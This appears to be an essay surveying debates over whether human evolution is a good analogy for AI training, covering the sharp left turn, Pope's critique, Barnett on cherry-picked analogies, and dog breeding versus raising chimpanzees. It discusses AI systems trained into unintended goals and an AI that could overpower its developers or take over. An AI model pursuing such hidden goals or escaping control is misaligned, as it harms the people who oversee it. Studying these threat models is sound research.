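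The most disputed analogy in this debate compares evolution with the training of AI. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* describes this as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's main argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts every number in the network slightly, in whichever direction improves the network's score.

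The argument often starts from the claim that evolution has a goal. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) points out, evolution is not a person and has no goals, but the argument works without one. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and various desires can have that effect. An ancestor who liked sex and rich food tended to have more surviving children, whether or not she cared about having descendants. Training also favours whatever scores well, and the example of the coding agent showed that very different motives can earn the same score.

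Human evolution supports the modest conclusion that a process which selects for one thing can produce a system that wants another. Even the 2026 critique accepts that humans are a counterexample to the claim that a selection process always produces a desire for what it selects. The dispute is about whether evolution also shows that a badly aimed AI is likely, or very hard to avoid. Human evolution is a single case, so we can't estimate a failure rate from it.

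Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the analogy compares the wrong processes. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.) Each generation of animals performs many billions of learning steps, but what its members learned is lost when they die, and evolution has only slightly changed the balance of inherited traits. Pope also denies that modern humans are like an AI trained in one environment and then released into another, and compares them instead to new systems trained from scratch in the second environment.

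This undermines the use of contraception as an example of a trained system going wrong after release. Evolution still illustrates how selecting for something can fail to produce a desire for it, as some defenders point out when they call the objection a quibble. But predicting what happens to one trained AI after release requires a closer comparison.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that we no longer need such a distant comparison. If most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, that is a reasonable starting point for guessing about the next war. It would be absurd to use it for a war that is already going on, when there is direct evidence about that war. Likewise, researchers in 2005 had little to go on except broad analogies, but now they can study how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations. (A footnote admits that this is also an analogy.)

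The same critique questions whether humans have strayed so far from what natural selection favours. An animal that put spare copies of its DNA in every cell would have more DNA but no more offspring, so natural selection favours passing on traits, and many people do want descendants who resemble them. A commenter replied that humans produce far more babies than chance would, but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as "aligned" depends on what we mean by the word, and the analogy doesn't help us choose a meaning.

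Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress some of the differences. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that all the information natural selection accumulated had to fit into about 3 billion letters of DNA. With four possible letters, each takes 2 bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 2 bytes each take up 810,000 megabytes, over a thousand times as much.

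People draw opposite lessons from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think genes for real friendliness were a compact way to make people seem friendly to one another. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it needn't find that solution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a small genome could hardly make every brain want something as abstract as genetic success. If so, evolution's failure to do this is very weak evidence about a process that adjusts the "brain" directly. These points are compatible, because the difference may make human kindness less likely to arise by accident and also make a chosen goal easier to instil on purpose. We therefore can't simply count the difference against the analogy.

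The philosopher Will MacAskill lists further advantages that AI developers have over evolution. They can observe an AI in many carefully chosen environments, partly inspect its workings, and train it not to seek power. One defender replied that these points concern the whole process of developing an AI, whereas the analogy concerns only what a single training run produces. The defender said the book reaches its strong conclusion by adding that some faults are hard to notice or correct, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs. If that is the argument, the conclusion depends mostly on these added premises, which need evidence from AI.

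### Which differences matter?

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues against treating evolution as an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Evolution is not a separate system and has no explicit objective. It can also return to earlier states, as in side-blotched lizards, where the most common throat colour seems to change in a repeating cycle. The post concludes that people should be careful about comparing evolution with AI training.

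A commenter objected to this "analogy-target policing", meaning complaints that two things differ, made without considering why they are being compared. A difference matters only if it undermines the point of the comparison. Evolution began billions of years before machine learning, for example, but nobody's argument depends on that. The commenter added that AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, also faces an opponent that keeps changing, though its training is clearly optimisation. The post's author replied that they were now substantially less confident, and that their real concern was whether Hubinger and colleagues' definition needed changing. The cycling lizards are a reasonable objection to that definition, but they do little to weaken the claim that selection can produce unexpected desires.

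### Can the evolution analogy predict anything?

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* records a debate on whether the analogy between evolution and AI has made any successful predictions of its own. A defender of the analogy listed many parallels. One compares a network that fits its training data so closely that it does badly on other data to a species that adapts so closely to one habitat that it does badly in others. Another compares inputs that fool a network to chemicals that poison an organism.

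A critic replied that finding parallels after the fact is weak evidence that an analogy is useful for prediction. The analogy to the brain has a better record because it inspired some successful network designs, while the critic knew of no advance in machine learning inspired by evolution. The defender answered that ideas for new designs are only one kind of prediction, and that the analogy to evolution might be better for predicting general facts.

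One exchange shows how hard it is to judge such predictions afterwards. The critic pointed out that engineers usually make smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on, which didn't seem to match evolution. The defender answered that more complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA, so someone clever might have predicted the smaller adjustments, though nobody in the exchange had. Writing down a prediction based on evolution and a rival one based on the brain before running an experiment on a network would be more convincing.

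### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett complains more broadly that people use analogies as arguments about AI risk when they should give detailed reasons. He collected ten examples in which writers and researchers compared AI to aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus and other things. He thinks such comparisons leave people with a vivid picture of how future AIs will behave that isn't based on a reliable model.

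Barnett particularly objects to choosing analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates what could happen, but sees no reason to think it shows what is likely any better than the dog does. He would accept an analogy as evidence about likelihood if somebody searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't support their argument, and worked out how often each result occurred.

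Several readers defended analogies. One said we should judge the point a speaker is making rather than the comparison they chose, since any two things differ in countless ways. Another pointed out that Barnett's own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", makes them sound like children. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument. A third thought aliens might be a safer comparison than today's language models, because people know they can't predict aliens but may be overconfident about something familiar.

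Barnett's objection is fair when a speaker uses only the chimpanzee as an analogy. But the chimpanzee and the dog make a rough matched pair, because people can raise both with equal care, and the main difference is that breeders have selected dogs over many generations for living with people. The question is then whether training an AI is more like raising an animal or breeding one.

*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* favours breeding as a model of training for a particular task. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly thought that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the present range of human behaviour. He thought that with careful breeders the method might keep working far beyond human abilities before it broke down. A defender of the evolution analogy replied that breeding leaves out the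 later change in what an AI could do. Breeders can watch how a dog treats children, but nobody can safely test whether an AI would take over by giving it the power to do so. The analogy with dog breeding is therefore fair only for an AI whose options stay within what its developers have tested, not for one that could overpower them.
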